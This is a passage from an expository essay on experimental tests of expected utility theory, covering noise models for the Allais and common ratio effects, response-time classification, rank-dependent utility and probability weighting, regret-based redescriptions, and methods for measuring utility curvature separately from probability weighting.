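But noise of this kind doesn't explain all of the choices. In one version, 19% of 79 people took a sure $8 over an 80% chance of $30, but only 4% took a 40% chance of $8 over a 32% chance of $30. Most people clearly preferred the $30 gamble, so if the second choice were harder, more of them should have picked the $8 there by mistake. In 18 versions, the gamble had an 80% or 90% chance of winning $30, and the sure amount was at least $2 below the gamble's average valuation. Standard switches outnumbered reverse ones in 17 of these. Only five of the differences are significant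 on their own, but the simple noise model predicts that most would go the other way. According to the appendix itself, the data are inconsistent with expected utility plus identically distributed errors.

### Two ways to make expected utility noisy

In the example with 3,000 and 4,000, the person works out the expected utilities correctly, and a random error then disturbs the comparison. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, question whether this is the right way to add randomness to expected utility. The alternative is that the utility function itself varies randomly from one occasion to the next, for example with the person's mood, and the person maximises its expected value without error.

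The two models make different predictions. Suppose that u(3,000) is 0.85 three quarters of the time and 0.75 otherwise. The person then takes the safer option 75% of the time in both pairs, because scaling the probabilities never changes which option is better under a given utility function. If people are random in this way, any real drop between the pairs in the share choosing the safer option is evidence against expected utility, and most economists interpreted the old experiments correctly.

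Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer the random utility function on theoretical grounds. When each lottery gets its own independent error, the resulting ranking violates independence with probability one, so it's strange to call the model a version of expected utility. Under this model, a person can also choose a lottery that is worse whatever their attitude to risk. In one of their examples, a person never takes a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, but takes a 25% chance of $10 over a 22.5% chance of $30 about 21% of the time.

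They find this example counterintuitive. It also closely resembles how people make mistakes, since the second comparison is closer. A random utility function can't fully explain human choice. If more money is always better, such a function never leads to a dominated choice, but the students in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment often paid more for a lottery they could have bought for less. Someone can accept the axiom and still misjudge close cases, and the additive model is a reasonable first attempt at describing that person.

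Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that valuation tests can be biased even under additive noise, which the tests were introduced to deal with, so their objection holds whichever model is better. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the prize. An 80% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it is worth $16 for sure. If an error of +0.2 or −0.2, equally likely, disturbs the comparison, the person will state (4.2)² = $17.64 or (3.8)² = $14.44, an average of $16.04. When all probabilities are scaled to a quarter, the same error counts four times as much, so the answers become (4.8)² = $23.04 or (3.2)² = $10.24, an average of $16.64. Because utility is curved, errors that average zero in utility do not average zero in dollars.

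More generally, for a gamble with a winning chance above 50%, any pair of positive average valuations is compatible with expected utility, given a suitable curvature of the utility function and suitable errors that are symmetric around zero. The most extreme pairs need extreme curvature, but moderate curvature still allows a wide range. With square-root utility and an 80% chance of $30, each average can lie anywhere between $19.20 and $38.40.

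Counting how many people deviate in each direction, as in the 30 comparisons above, avoids the problem of curvature, but it fails if the errors in a person's two answers are correlated in certain ways. For example, the first answer might usually come out slightly above the second and occasionally far below it. Most people would then appear to deviate in the same direction, even if each error is symmetric around zero.

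These proofs show that valuation tests can mislead, but not that the 2024 results did. If errors are additive and of equal size, and extra money matters less and less, as is usually assumed, the averages are biased towards finding a common ratio effect. The $25 example illustrates this, and McGranaghan and colleagues had already proved it in their appendix. That bias can't explain why they found so little of the effect. To hide a real effect, the errors would have to take some other form, and nobody has shown that they do.

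### Whether the majority changes sides

If the right model of noise is uncertain, a test that works under several models would help. Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests for paired choices. The weak test rejects expected utility if the share choosing the safer option differs between the two pairs. The strong test rejects it only if the majority changes sides. The person who chose the safer option 75% and then 56% of the time fails the weak test but passes the strong one. With additive noise, scaling can bring that person's choices close to 50–50 but not past that point.

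Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test gives the right answer under a wide range of noise models, including additive errors and random utility functions. They apply it to the 143 experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected. In 79% of these experiments, a larger share of participants chose the safer option in the first pair than in the second. The majority switched from the safer option in the first pair to the riskier one in the second in 41% of the experiments, and switched the other way in 7%. In the 2024 paired choices, the majority switched in each direction 10% of the time.

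Going by the counts in the 2022 appendix, the majority choice flipped in the standard direction in 12 of the 120 versions and in the reverse direction in another 12. The direction was related to the chance of winning. The gamble in the first pair had an 80% or 90% chance of winning in 11 of the standard flips, and a chance of 50% or less in 11 of the reverse flips. Allais's example, with a 98% chance, and Kahneman and Tversky's, with an 80% chance, belong with the standard flips.

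The strong test can wrongly indicate a violation when an experimenter applies it to a group. Suppose everyone makes the same errors as in the first example, but two thirds of the group have u(3,000) = 0.90 and the rest, who love risk, have u(3,000) = 0.40. All the cautious people take the safer option in the first pair, and 62.5% of them do in the second. The risk lovers always take the riskier option. The share choosing the safer option then falls from 67% to 42%, so the majority changes sides although nobody's underlying preferences violate the axiom. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say that group data are useful only to the extent that the group shares some common preferences. Most of the 143 experiments asked each person each question once, so a change in the majority's choice is stronger evidence of a violation than a drop in the safer option's share, but it isn't proof.

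They reply that a test which allows for every such possibility will hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated an agent that follows prospect theory and breaks the axiom. It prefers $12 for sure to a 50% chance of $30, but prefers a 10% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $12. In each of 10,000 simulated experiments, the agent made 100 noisy choices per pair. The results fell outside the limits that McGranaghan and colleagues allow for noise in only 3 experiments, while the strong test rejected expected utility in 9,727. Most of the 143 experiments lie within those limits, but this is only weak evidence for expected utility. It is also only weak evidence against it, since mixed groups that obey the axiom can produce the same results.

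A second calculation shows that an experiment can easily miss the effect if its prizes and probabilities are poorly chosen. Echenique and Tserenjigmid gave another prospect-theory agent, this time without noise, all 3,645 common ratio tests that can be built from whole-dollar prizes up to $10 and probabilities and scaling factors in steps of 0.1. The agent reversed its preference in 383 of them, or 10.5%. In the rest, it found one option so much more attractive that scaling the probabilities did not change its choice. In all 383 reversals, the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value.

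When the questions cover a wide range, even an agent that thoroughly violates the axiom might make standard flips no more often than the 2024 participants, who made them 10% of the time. But the simulated agent never made a reverse flip, while the participants made as many reverse flips as standard ones. The wider range of questions therefore diluted the classic effect and also revealed violations in the other direction.

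### Separating noise from preference in individuals

Repeating each choice lets experimenters study one person at a time, which avoids the problem of a mixed group. The majority of a person's choices could still mislead if the errors were lopsided. Someone might prefer the riskier option on average but have many small errors towards the safer one and a few large errors the other way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to rule this out. People decide faster when one option seems much better, so a quick choice suggests a large perceived difference.

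Their criterion is that for every time limit, however short, the person must have chosen the safer option within that limit at least as often as the riskier one. In symbols, if p(S) and p(R) are the shares of choices for the safer and riskier options, and F(t) is the fraction of those choices made within time t, then

p(S)F_S(t) − p(R)F_R(t) ≥ 0 for all t.

If this criterion holds, with a strict inequality for some t, every model in a broad class that fits the data implies a preference for the safer option. When neither option satisfies the criterion, the method is inconclusive. For example, one student chose the riskier option in 6 of 11 repetitions of a second pair, but the response times didn't confirm a preference, so the student didn't count as showing the common ratio effect.

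The method classified preferences in 89% of cases. The table shows the students whose preferences it could classify in both pairs of a test.

| Test | Students classified | Preferred riskier option, first pair | Preferred riskier option, second pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common ratio I | 94 | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| Common ratio II | 95 | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Common ratio III | 97 | 14.4% | 51.6% |
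| Common consequence IV | 84 | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| Common consequence V | 90 | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Common consequence VI | 93 | 34.4% | 52.7% |

In the first common ratio test, 8 students preferred the riskier option in the first pair and 57 did in the second. So at least 49 of the 115 students had the standard pattern of preferences, even if everyone the method couldn't classify obeyed the axiom. The common consequence effect was weaker, and it was absent in one of the three tests.

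This is the best evidence that the common ratio effect is more than random error, but it assumes that errors average zero and that people take the same time to act on a preference of a given strength, whichever option it favours. The second assumption could fail if people process a sure amount faster because it's simpler. That would make the safer option look better in the first pair, though it would have to account for a very large difference. The experiment also covers only six tests, with small prizes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate their common ratio design with a choice between 16 francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21, which is very close to Kahneman and Tversky's question. By "true preferences" they mean stable tendencies, so a person who makes the same mistake every time would count as having a preference.

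### Errors in valuations

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suspect that the 2024 valuations failed to show the effect because their errors were not symmetric. Psychologists and economists have long known that people may choose one lottery over another yet name a higher price for the one they rejected.

Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, provide direct evidence of systematic errors. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with equal expected value, such as a 2% chance of $30 (riskier) and a 20% chance of $3 (safer). In other pairs the two lotteries were more alike, such as an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. People valued each lottery against four different yardsticks, adjusting either a prize or a probability until they were indifferent. The yardstick shouldn't affect which lottery is worth more, but it did:

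| What people adjusted | Lottery valued higher when the riskier one had a 2% or 4% chance | Lottery valued higher when it had a 16% or 18% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prize paid with 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| The chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A prize paid with 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| The chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

Random errors without a systematic direction can't easily explain the violations. If such errors are independent, a person's rankings under two yardsticks should disagree at most half the time. But for the pair with a 2% chance of $30, 73% of people reversed their ranking between the last two yardsticks.

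Shubatt and Yang suggest that when a lottery is hard to compare with a range of possible answers, people's valuations move towards the middle of that range. The 2024 data fit this. Participants valued a 10% chance of $30 at about $7 to $9 on average, although its expected value is $3.

But the same paper defends the 2024 design. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a comparison is hard when the options' expected utilities are close relative to how much their possible outcomes differ. Scaling all the probabilities down reduces both differences by the same proportion, so the two valuation tasks are equally hard. The systematic errors are then the same in both tasks, and the gap between the answers still shows whether there is a common ratio preference.

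This defence conflicts with McGranaghan and colleagues' reason for using valuations, which was their worry that scaling down the probabilities makes comparisons more error-prone. If it doesn't, noise won't create a common ratio effect in choices either, and the older choice experiments are less suspect.

The evidence suggests that scaling adds some noise, but less than the additive model implies. In Zurich, the response-time method could classify 93% of preferences in first pairs and 86% in second pairs. In the 2024 experiment, additive errors of equal size would make valuation errors five times as large at a scaling factor of 0.2. The standard deviation of the named middle prizes was only 2% to 11% higher in the scaled task. (The answer sheets limited answers to about $0 to $30, which would hide some of the difference.)

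### What would decide the question

McGranaghan and colleagues have established that a falling share of safe choices isn't enough to refute expected utility, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree. But the Zurich experiment shows that many people have a stable common ratio preference in questions like the classic ones. The 2024 valuations support the same conclusion for those questions, as does *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 2,102 people. In the follow-up, the effect weakens as the scaling factor rises.

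Further from the classic numbers, valuations and choices sometimes give different results. When people named the middle prize with a 90% chance and a scaling factor of 0.6, 160 deviated in the reverse direction and 79 in the standard one. Yet in all eight versions of the choice test with those probabilities, standard switches outnumbered reverse ones. Either noise distorted the choices or systematic errors distorted the valuations, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which.

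A better experiment would first find the sure amount at which each person is indifferent in the first pair, then repeat both choices many times at that amount. For someone who obeys the axiom, the difference in expected utility is zero in both pairs, so symmetric noise would split their choices 50–50 in each. Someone with a common ratio preference would keep choosing the riskier option in the second pair. Response times would help detect asymmetric errors. The experiment would also need to cover a wide range of probabilities.

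Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, registered a study that would provide the range. They planned to collect 20 valuations and 20 choices from each of 2,000 people. The questions would cover 25 locations in two regions of the probability triangle, including the upper left, which few experiments have explored.

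## What utility curvature and probability weighting can each explain

If many people really do prefer the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, they must value gambles in a way that differs from expected utility. Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with two components, utility curvature and probability weighting. Utility curvature is how quickly the utility of extra money falls or rises. Probability weighting is treating a probability p as if it were some other number w(p).

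### Why curvature cannot produce a switch

No utility function, however curved, can explain a switch between the two pairs of a standard test, because under expected utility both pairs reduce to the same inequality. In the common ratio test, for example, a person who switched would need u(3,000) to be both above and below 0.80 u(4,000).

Curvature does determine which option a person takes in both choices. If u(x) = xᵃ, then u(3,000)/u(4,000) = 0.75ᵃ, which is above 0.80 when a is below about 0.78. People whose a is below that value take the safer option both times, and those whose a is above it take the riskier one.

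### Rabin's limit on curvature

Curvature is also a poor explanation of ordinary caution when the stakes are small. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who turns down modest gambles must also turn down extremely favourable large ones. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 50–50 gamble between losing $10 and gaining $11. An expected utility maximiser who refuses it at every level of wealth must also refuse any 50–50 gamble that could lose $100, however large the possible gain.

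The proof assumes that utility depends on total wealth and that extra money never becomes more valuable as wealth grows. Refusing the small gamble means that the next $11 is worth no more than the last $10. The last $10 is in turn worth at most 10/11 of the last $11. So each $11 of wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 below it. Let the last $11 the person owns be worth 1. All possible winnings together are then worth at most

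10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10.

As wealth falls, each successive $11 lost is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the $11 before it. If the first $11 lost is worth 1 unit of utility, losing $99 lowers utility by at least 1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁸, or about 13.6 units, which is more than any prize can offset.

The person need only refuse the small bet up to some level of wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2001) cites Rabin's figures for someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever their wealth is $300,000 or less. With $290,000, this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $160 billion.

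Cox and Sadiraj object that the axioms don't say what an outcome is, so utility could depend on the gain or loss from the gamble instead of on total wealth. Someone who counts each dollar lost twice as much as each dollar gained refuses to risk $10 for $11, whether rich or poor, but will risk $100 for $201. Their indifference lines in the probability triangle are still straight and parallel, so their preferences satisfy independence. One drawback, which Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge, is that someone whose utility depends only on gains and losses would put the same amount into a risky asset at any level of wealth.

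Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether people treat gains and losses this way. Of their 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% refused to risk €10 for €11. The students then made two choices. In one, they would receive €11 and could then accept or turn down a roughly 50–50 gamble between losing €10 and winning €11. In the other, they would receive €1 and could then choose between a sure €10 and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing. In both, turning down the gamble left them with €11, and accepting it left them with €1 or €22. But 78% turned it down when it involved a loss, compared with 62% when it didn't. Someone who cares only about final wealth would make the same choice both times.

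Rabin's result is good evidence that the curvature of utility over wealth doesn't explain small-stakes caution. Utility over gains and losses can explain that caution without violating the independence axiom, so the result isn't evidence against the axiom.

### Why weights depend on rank

The obvious way to add probability weighting is to replace each probability p in the expected utility formula with w(p), roughly as Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory did in 1979. But this can lead someone to choose a gamble over a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. If a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, for example, someone with linear utility would value a gamble with ten equally likely prizes, from $90 to $99, at about $180, and would choose it over a sure $100.

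Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows where weighting each outcome's probability separately goes wrong. When a gamble's best prize falls gradually until it equals the second best, the two outcomes become one, with weight w(p₁ + p₂) instead of w(p₁) + w(p₂). If w(p₁ + p₂) is larger, the gamble's value jumps up as the prize gets worse. If it is smaller, the value jumps down when the second prize rises to equal the first.

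*On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) proves that requiring the weights to add up to 1 only brings back expected utility. With three outcomes, the requirement gives w(p) + w(q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1. Merging the first two outcomes into one gives w(p + q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1. So w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), and the only increasing function with this property and w(1) = 1 is w(p) = p.

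The economist John Quiggin's solution was to apply w to the probability of getting a given outcome *or anything better*. If x₁ is the best outcome, x₂ the second best and so on, the value of a lottery is

Σ πᵢu(xᵢ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁),

with π₁ = w(p₁). This is rank-dependent utility. The weights always add up to 1, and improving a prize always raises the lottery's value. When w(p) = p, the formula is expected utility.

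The ranks also have a psychological interpretation. In Diecidue and Wakker's example, a pessimist faces equal chances of 30, 20 and 10, and gives the 10 half of their attention, the 20 a third and the 30 a sixth. If the 20 becomes a 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome, so the pessimist gives it less attention even though its probability hasn't changed. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this formula as a standard of rationality.

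In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) adopted rank-dependent weights and revised their theory into cumulative prospect theory, which weights gains and losses separately and makes losses count more. They acknowledge that the theory can't explain why people choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to see. This limitation matters because the students in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment often made such choices.

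### The two tests with weighted probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Among their 25 subjects, the median value of γ was 0.61 for gains, and the median utility function was u(x) = x^0.88. These give the following weights:

| p | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
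| w(p) | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.607 | 0.912 |

The function is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. The raw answers show the same pattern. The median subject valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 99% chance at $188, so the first percentage point was worth $10 and the last $12. The 40 points between a 10% chance and a 50% chance were worth only $56.

For the common ratio test, set u(3,000) = 1, so that u(4,000) = (4/3)^0.88 ≈ 1.29.

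| | Value of safer option | Value of riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 1 | 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78 |
| Second pair | 0.29 | 0.261 × 1.29 = 0.34 |

This person takes the sure 3,000 in the first pair and gambles in the second. In this example, probability weighting alone produces the switch, because the person would still switch if their utility were linear, but would gamble in both pairs if they had the same utility function and no weighting.

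More generally, let the first pair offer x for sure or a chance p of a larger prize y, and let the second pair multiply both probabilities by r. A person makes the standard switch when

w(p) < u(x)/u(y) < w(rp)/w(r).

In the example, the limits are 0.61 and 0.90, and the utility ratio is 0.78. Under expected utility both limits equal p, so a switch is impossible. A person switches only if their utility ratio falls between the limits, which depends on the curvature of their utility function. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that arbitrarily chosen prizes and probabilities often fail to produce the effect even under prospect theory.

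A weighting function therefore allows the standard effect if w(rp) > w(r)w(p), and the reverse effect if w(rp) < w(r)w(p). Weighting probabilities isn't enough by itself to allow either effect. If w(p) = p², for example, the two sides are equal and neither switch can happen.

For the common consequence test, let the riskier option in the first pair have a chance a of the top prize y and a chance b of nothing, and otherwise pay the middle prize x. The rank-dependent formula implies a standard switch when

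w(a + b) < w(a)u(y)/u(x) < w(a) + 1 − w(1 − b).

Some utility function will satisfy this if 1 − w(1 − b) > w(a + b) − w(a), which means that the final step up to certainty adds more weight than the equal step from a to a + b. Tversky and Kahneman derive the same condition. In Allais's version, a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, so the step from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 and the step from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009.

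But the median subject wouldn't make Allais's switch. The limits require 5 million to have between 1.05 and 1.47 times the utility of 1 million. With u(x) = x^0.88, 5 million has 4.1 times the utility, so this person gambles in both pairs. To produce the switch, the exponent would have to be below about 0.24. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from prizes of at most $400, and utility may well flatten that much for sums in the millions. They also found that their formula fits well only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and Allais's test depends on w(0.99). Weighting makes the switch possible in Allais's example, but only if utility is also very curved.

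The reverse effects are a bigger problem for this weighting function. For any γ between 0 and 1, it satisfies w(rp) > w(r)w(p), so it can't produce a reverse switch in a common ratio test that starts from a sure amount. (The inequality holds because the sum of several numbers' γ-th powers is greater than the γ-th power of their sum.) The function also fails in Blavatskyy's common consequence test with an even division of probability (a = b = 0.25). It rises by 0.43 between 75% and 100% but by only 0.13 between 25% and 50%, which rules out a reverse switch, yet 44% of the subjects made one. A different function could allow this switch, but it would have to rise more between 25% and 50% than between 75% and 100%, which is the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

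Weighting can also explain why people turn down small gambles. With linear utility, a person at any level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 if w(0.5) is below 10/21, or about 0.476. This avoids Rabin's original absurdity, though Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to non-expected utility theories in general. To test the explanation, Bleichrodt and colleagues found the probability that each student weighted as one half, which averaged 63%. They then offered each student a gamble with that probability of winning €11 and otherwise losing €10. Under rank-dependent utility the students should have accepted, but 74% refused. Loss aversion seems to explain this kind of caution better.

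### Theories that drop independence without weighting probabilities

Betweenness theories keep a weaker version of independence. If P and Q are equally good, any mixture of the two must be as good as either, but mixing each with a third lottery may make one mixture better than the other. Indifference curves in the probability triangle are then straight but not necessarily parallel. The common ratio effect occurs if the curves are steeper than the line joining the two options in the first pair and flatter than the line joining the two in the second. Diecidue and Wakker note that such theories also follow from decision weights that depend on how good the whole lottery is instead of on the ranks of its outcomes.

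Disappointment aversion, which the economist Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, is a betweenness theory with one extra parameter, β. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and disappointing outcomes get 1 + β times their usual weight. If a lottery pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, the prize gets a weight of p/(1 + β(1 − p)). If β = 1 and utility is linear, the options in the first pair are worth 3,000 and 2,667, and those in the second are worth 429 and 444, so the person switches. The sure 3,000 keeps its full value because a sure amount can't disappoint. For lotteries with two outcomes, the theory is a special case of rank-dependent utility, as Bleichrodt and colleagues point out, so the usual common ratio test can't distinguish the two.

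In cautious expected utility, which Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues published in 2015, a person has several utility functions. Each one gives a sure amount that would be as good as the lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Every function values a sure amount at exactly that amount, so caution lowers only the value of risky options. Under the central axiom, a lottery that is at least as good as a sure amount must remain at least as good after both are mixed with a third lottery. Mixing may therefore lead people to abandon a sure option they preferred, but it may not lead them to switch from the lottery to the sure option. In Jain and Nielsen's main experiment, most violations of independence were this forbidden switch. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues described the opposite axiom in 2020, but it forbids the standard switch, in which people abandon the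 sure option.

### Redescribing the outcomes

All these theories accept that the classic switch violates independence, but a defender of the axiom can deny this by describing the outcomes more finely. In Allais's first pair, someone who gambles and loses gets "nothing, having given up a sure million", whereas in the second pair the loser just gets nothing. If these are different outcomes, the two pairs no longer differ only in the part that both options in a pair share, so the axiom doesn't require matching choices.

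The defence has quantitative implications. Let plain nothing have utility 0, 1 million utility 1 and 5 million utility 1.2. In the second pair the riskier option is better, by 0.12 to 0.11. For the safer option to be better in the first pair, the utility v of "nothing, having given up a sure million" must satisfy

0.11 > 0.12 + 0.01v,

so v must be below −1. The regret has to be worse than a million is good.

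*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives this approach a formal basis. In its framework, utility depends on both what the chosen option yields and what the rejected options would have yielded. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to fail to save one by withholding it. The paper shows that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when defined over actual and counterfactual outcomes together, though they can violate the axioms when only actual outcomes are considered.

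Koch and colleagues apply the framework to the test with 3,000 and 4,000. They use a regret formula from the 1980s, which adds 1 − e^(−λd) to the money received, where d is how much more the chosen option paid than the other. If the two lotteries are independent, the formula produces the standard switch when, for example, λ = 0.003. But with that value, missing out on 4,000 feels as bad as losing about 163,000, while the pleasure of choosing well is never worth more than 1. The example proves that regret could explain the switch, but it isn't a believable account of anyone's feelings.

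Tversky and Kahneman report evidence against regret as the explanation. They gave 156 money managers a common consequence test in which the payments depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index:

| Rise in the index | Below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer option, first pair | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Riskier option, first pair | $25,000 | nothing | $75,000 |
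| Safer option, second pair | nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Riskier option, second pair | nothing | nothing | $75,000 |

If the index rises by less than 30, both options in a pair pay the same, so there is nothing to regret. In the other two columns, the possible regrets are the same in both pairs. Regret therefore gives no reason to switch, but 53% of the managers made the standard switch.

A defender of the axiom could reply that missing out on $25,000 hurts more if it was certain. The description of an outcome would then have to include the probabilities in the rejected option. But if every description includes the whole menu, the same outcome never appears in two different choices. The axiom then can't relate one choice to another, so no set of choices could violate it, and we could not use it to predict what someone will do next.

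The axioms would still constrain preferences that nobody can observe from choices. Koch and colleagues ask the decision-maker to rank even policies that depend on knowing in advance how every option would turn out, although they note that no real policy can use such knowledge.

A finer description is more informative if it applies across many choices and rules out some of the ways people could choose. Counting losses separately from final wealth meets this standard because it implies that moving €10 from the prizes to the starting payment can change a choice, as it did in Rotterdam. Explaining choices by regret also yields a testable prediction, but it failed with the money managers. To reconcile the axiom with their choices, a defender would need to specify when certainty makes a missed prize worse, and by how much, before seeing the next set of choices.

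## Measuring utility curvature and probability weighting separately

Rank-dependent utility can produce Allais's switches only if a person has the right combination of utility curvature and probability weighting. To find out whether people do, researchers need to measure the two separately. The obvious measure, a certainty equivalent (the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a gamble), depends on both at once.

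Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $100 at $40. Under rank-dependent utility, with u(0) = 0, this means

u(40) = w(0.5)u(100).

The utility function u(x) = x^0.76 fits the answer if the person does not distort the probability, so that w(0.5) = 0.5. Linear utility with w(0.5) = 0.4 fits it just as well.

Asking about other chances of winning $100 doesn't help, because whatever increasing utility function we assume, we can match every answer by setting w(p) equal to the utility of the certainty equivalent divided by u(100). Varying the prize helps only partly. A gamble with a single prize has the value w(p)u(x), and raising both functions to the same power changes no choice between such gambles. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, with u(x) = x^0.88, therefore makes the same choices between single-prize gambles as someone with linear utility and the weighting function w(p)^1.14. The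 common ratio test uses only single-prize gambles, so no number of common ratio questions can separate curvature from weighting.

Researchers often add gambles with more prizes, assume formulas for the utility and probability weighting functions, and fit both at once. Qiu and Steiger (2009) object in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes* that the estimate of each component then depends on the estimate of the other.

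### The trade-off method

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to measure utility without knowing anything about w. Every question compares two gambles with the same probabilities, so the unknown weights cancel. Qiu and Steiger used it with 124 students in Jena, and added a second stage that measures w. Their procedure, with prizes in points, went as follows:

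1. One gamble pays 20 or 10 with equal chances. The other pays x₁ or nothing with equal chances. Find the x₁ that makes the student indifferent.
2. Replace the 20 with x₁, and find the x₂ that makes an even chance of x₂ or nothing as good as an even chance of x₁ or 10.
3. Continue in the same way up to x₆.
4. Find the probability p₁ at which x₁ for sure is as good as a p₁ chance of x₆ and otherwise 20. Do the same for x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅.

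Under rank-dependent utility, the indifference in step 1 means

w(0.5)u(x₁) + [1 − w(0.5)]u(0) = w(0.5)u(20) + [1 − w(0.5)]u(10),

and rearranging gives

u(x₁) − u(20) = [u(10) − u(0)] × [1 − w(0.5)]/w(0.5).

Step 2 gives the same right-hand side for u(x₂) − u(x₁). Its value is unknown, but it is the same at every step, so the amounts are equally spaced in utility. One student's sequence was 20, 37, 47, 57, 67, 77, 87, so from 37 upwards, every 10 points added the same utility.

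We can scale utility so that 20 has utility 0 and x₆ has utility 1, which gives x₁ a utility of 1/6, x₂ a utility of 2/6 and so on. The indifference in step 4 then gives w(p₁) = 1/6, w(p₂) = 2/6, up to w(p₅) = 5/6. If the student above found 57 for sure as good as a 60% chance of 87 and a 40% chance of 20, then w(0.6) would be 0.5.

The method assumes that a 50% chance gets the same weight in every question. Under rank-dependent utility, this holds only if the prizes keep their order, which is why the sequence starts at 20, above the 10. The method also assumes that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on what else the gamble could have paid, which could be false if people feel regret. Errors can carry forward, because each answer becomes part of the next question. A student who realises this can overstate x₁ to get better prizes later. Qiu and Steiger acknowledge that their procedure doesn't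 entirely remove this incentive.

Wakker and Deneffe tried the first stage on years of life. Subjects imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations that would give different numbers of years depending on the disease. Starting from 6 years, the 41 subjects in the analysis gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5. The steps get longer, so extra years add less and less utility, but the curvature is mild.

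The same subjects then valued 50–50 gambles in the conventional way. Under expected utility, the amount halfway in utility between 6 years and the top of the range should again have been 17.0 years. It was 15.2, so the conventional method made utility look more curved. Twenty subjects also named the probabilities that would make a gamble between the top and bottom of their range as good as each of the first three amounts in between. Expected utility predicts 25%, 50% and 75%, but the averages were 54%, 70% and 88%.

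A second experiment, about money, gave similar utility curvature. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people's greater caution about years of life comes from stronger departures from expected utility rather than from a more curved utility function. But they don't attribute the whole gap to probability weighting, because people who have to name a probability may pay more attention to probabilities than they otherwise would. Step 4 above also requires finding a probability, but Qiu and Steiger found it through a series of choices, which may reduce the problem. *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2011) presents another method, based on finding midpoints of the weighting function.

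### Estimates of the two components

Qiu and Steiger found no sign that the people with the most curved utility also weighted probabilities most pessimistically. Such a link would have let economists ignore weighting when they only wanted to rank people by caution. Of the 119 students they could classify on both components, 67 had concave utility, meaning that extra money mattered less and less, and 91 were pessimistic, meaning that they gave winning chances less than their full weight. Fifty-two students had both traits, compared with the 51 expected if the traits were unrelated. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.04.

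This result may understate the relationship. Students changed their answer 30% of the time when they repeated an earlier choice, and such noise pulls correlations towards zero. The chaining could also hide a correlation. If a student overstates x₆, their utility looks more concave than it is. A smaller chance of this inflated prize is then enough to match x₃, so the student also looks more optimistic than they are. Such errors would make concave utility go with optimism, offsetting any real tendency for it to go with pessimism. The published version of *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes* claims only that there is no strong positive correlation, which seems about right.

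Groups can also differ in only one component. Bleichrodt, Haridon and van Ass (2016) compared top professional hockey players with recreational ones and found that the professionals gave more weight to the probability of winning, while the two groups had very similar utility curvature.

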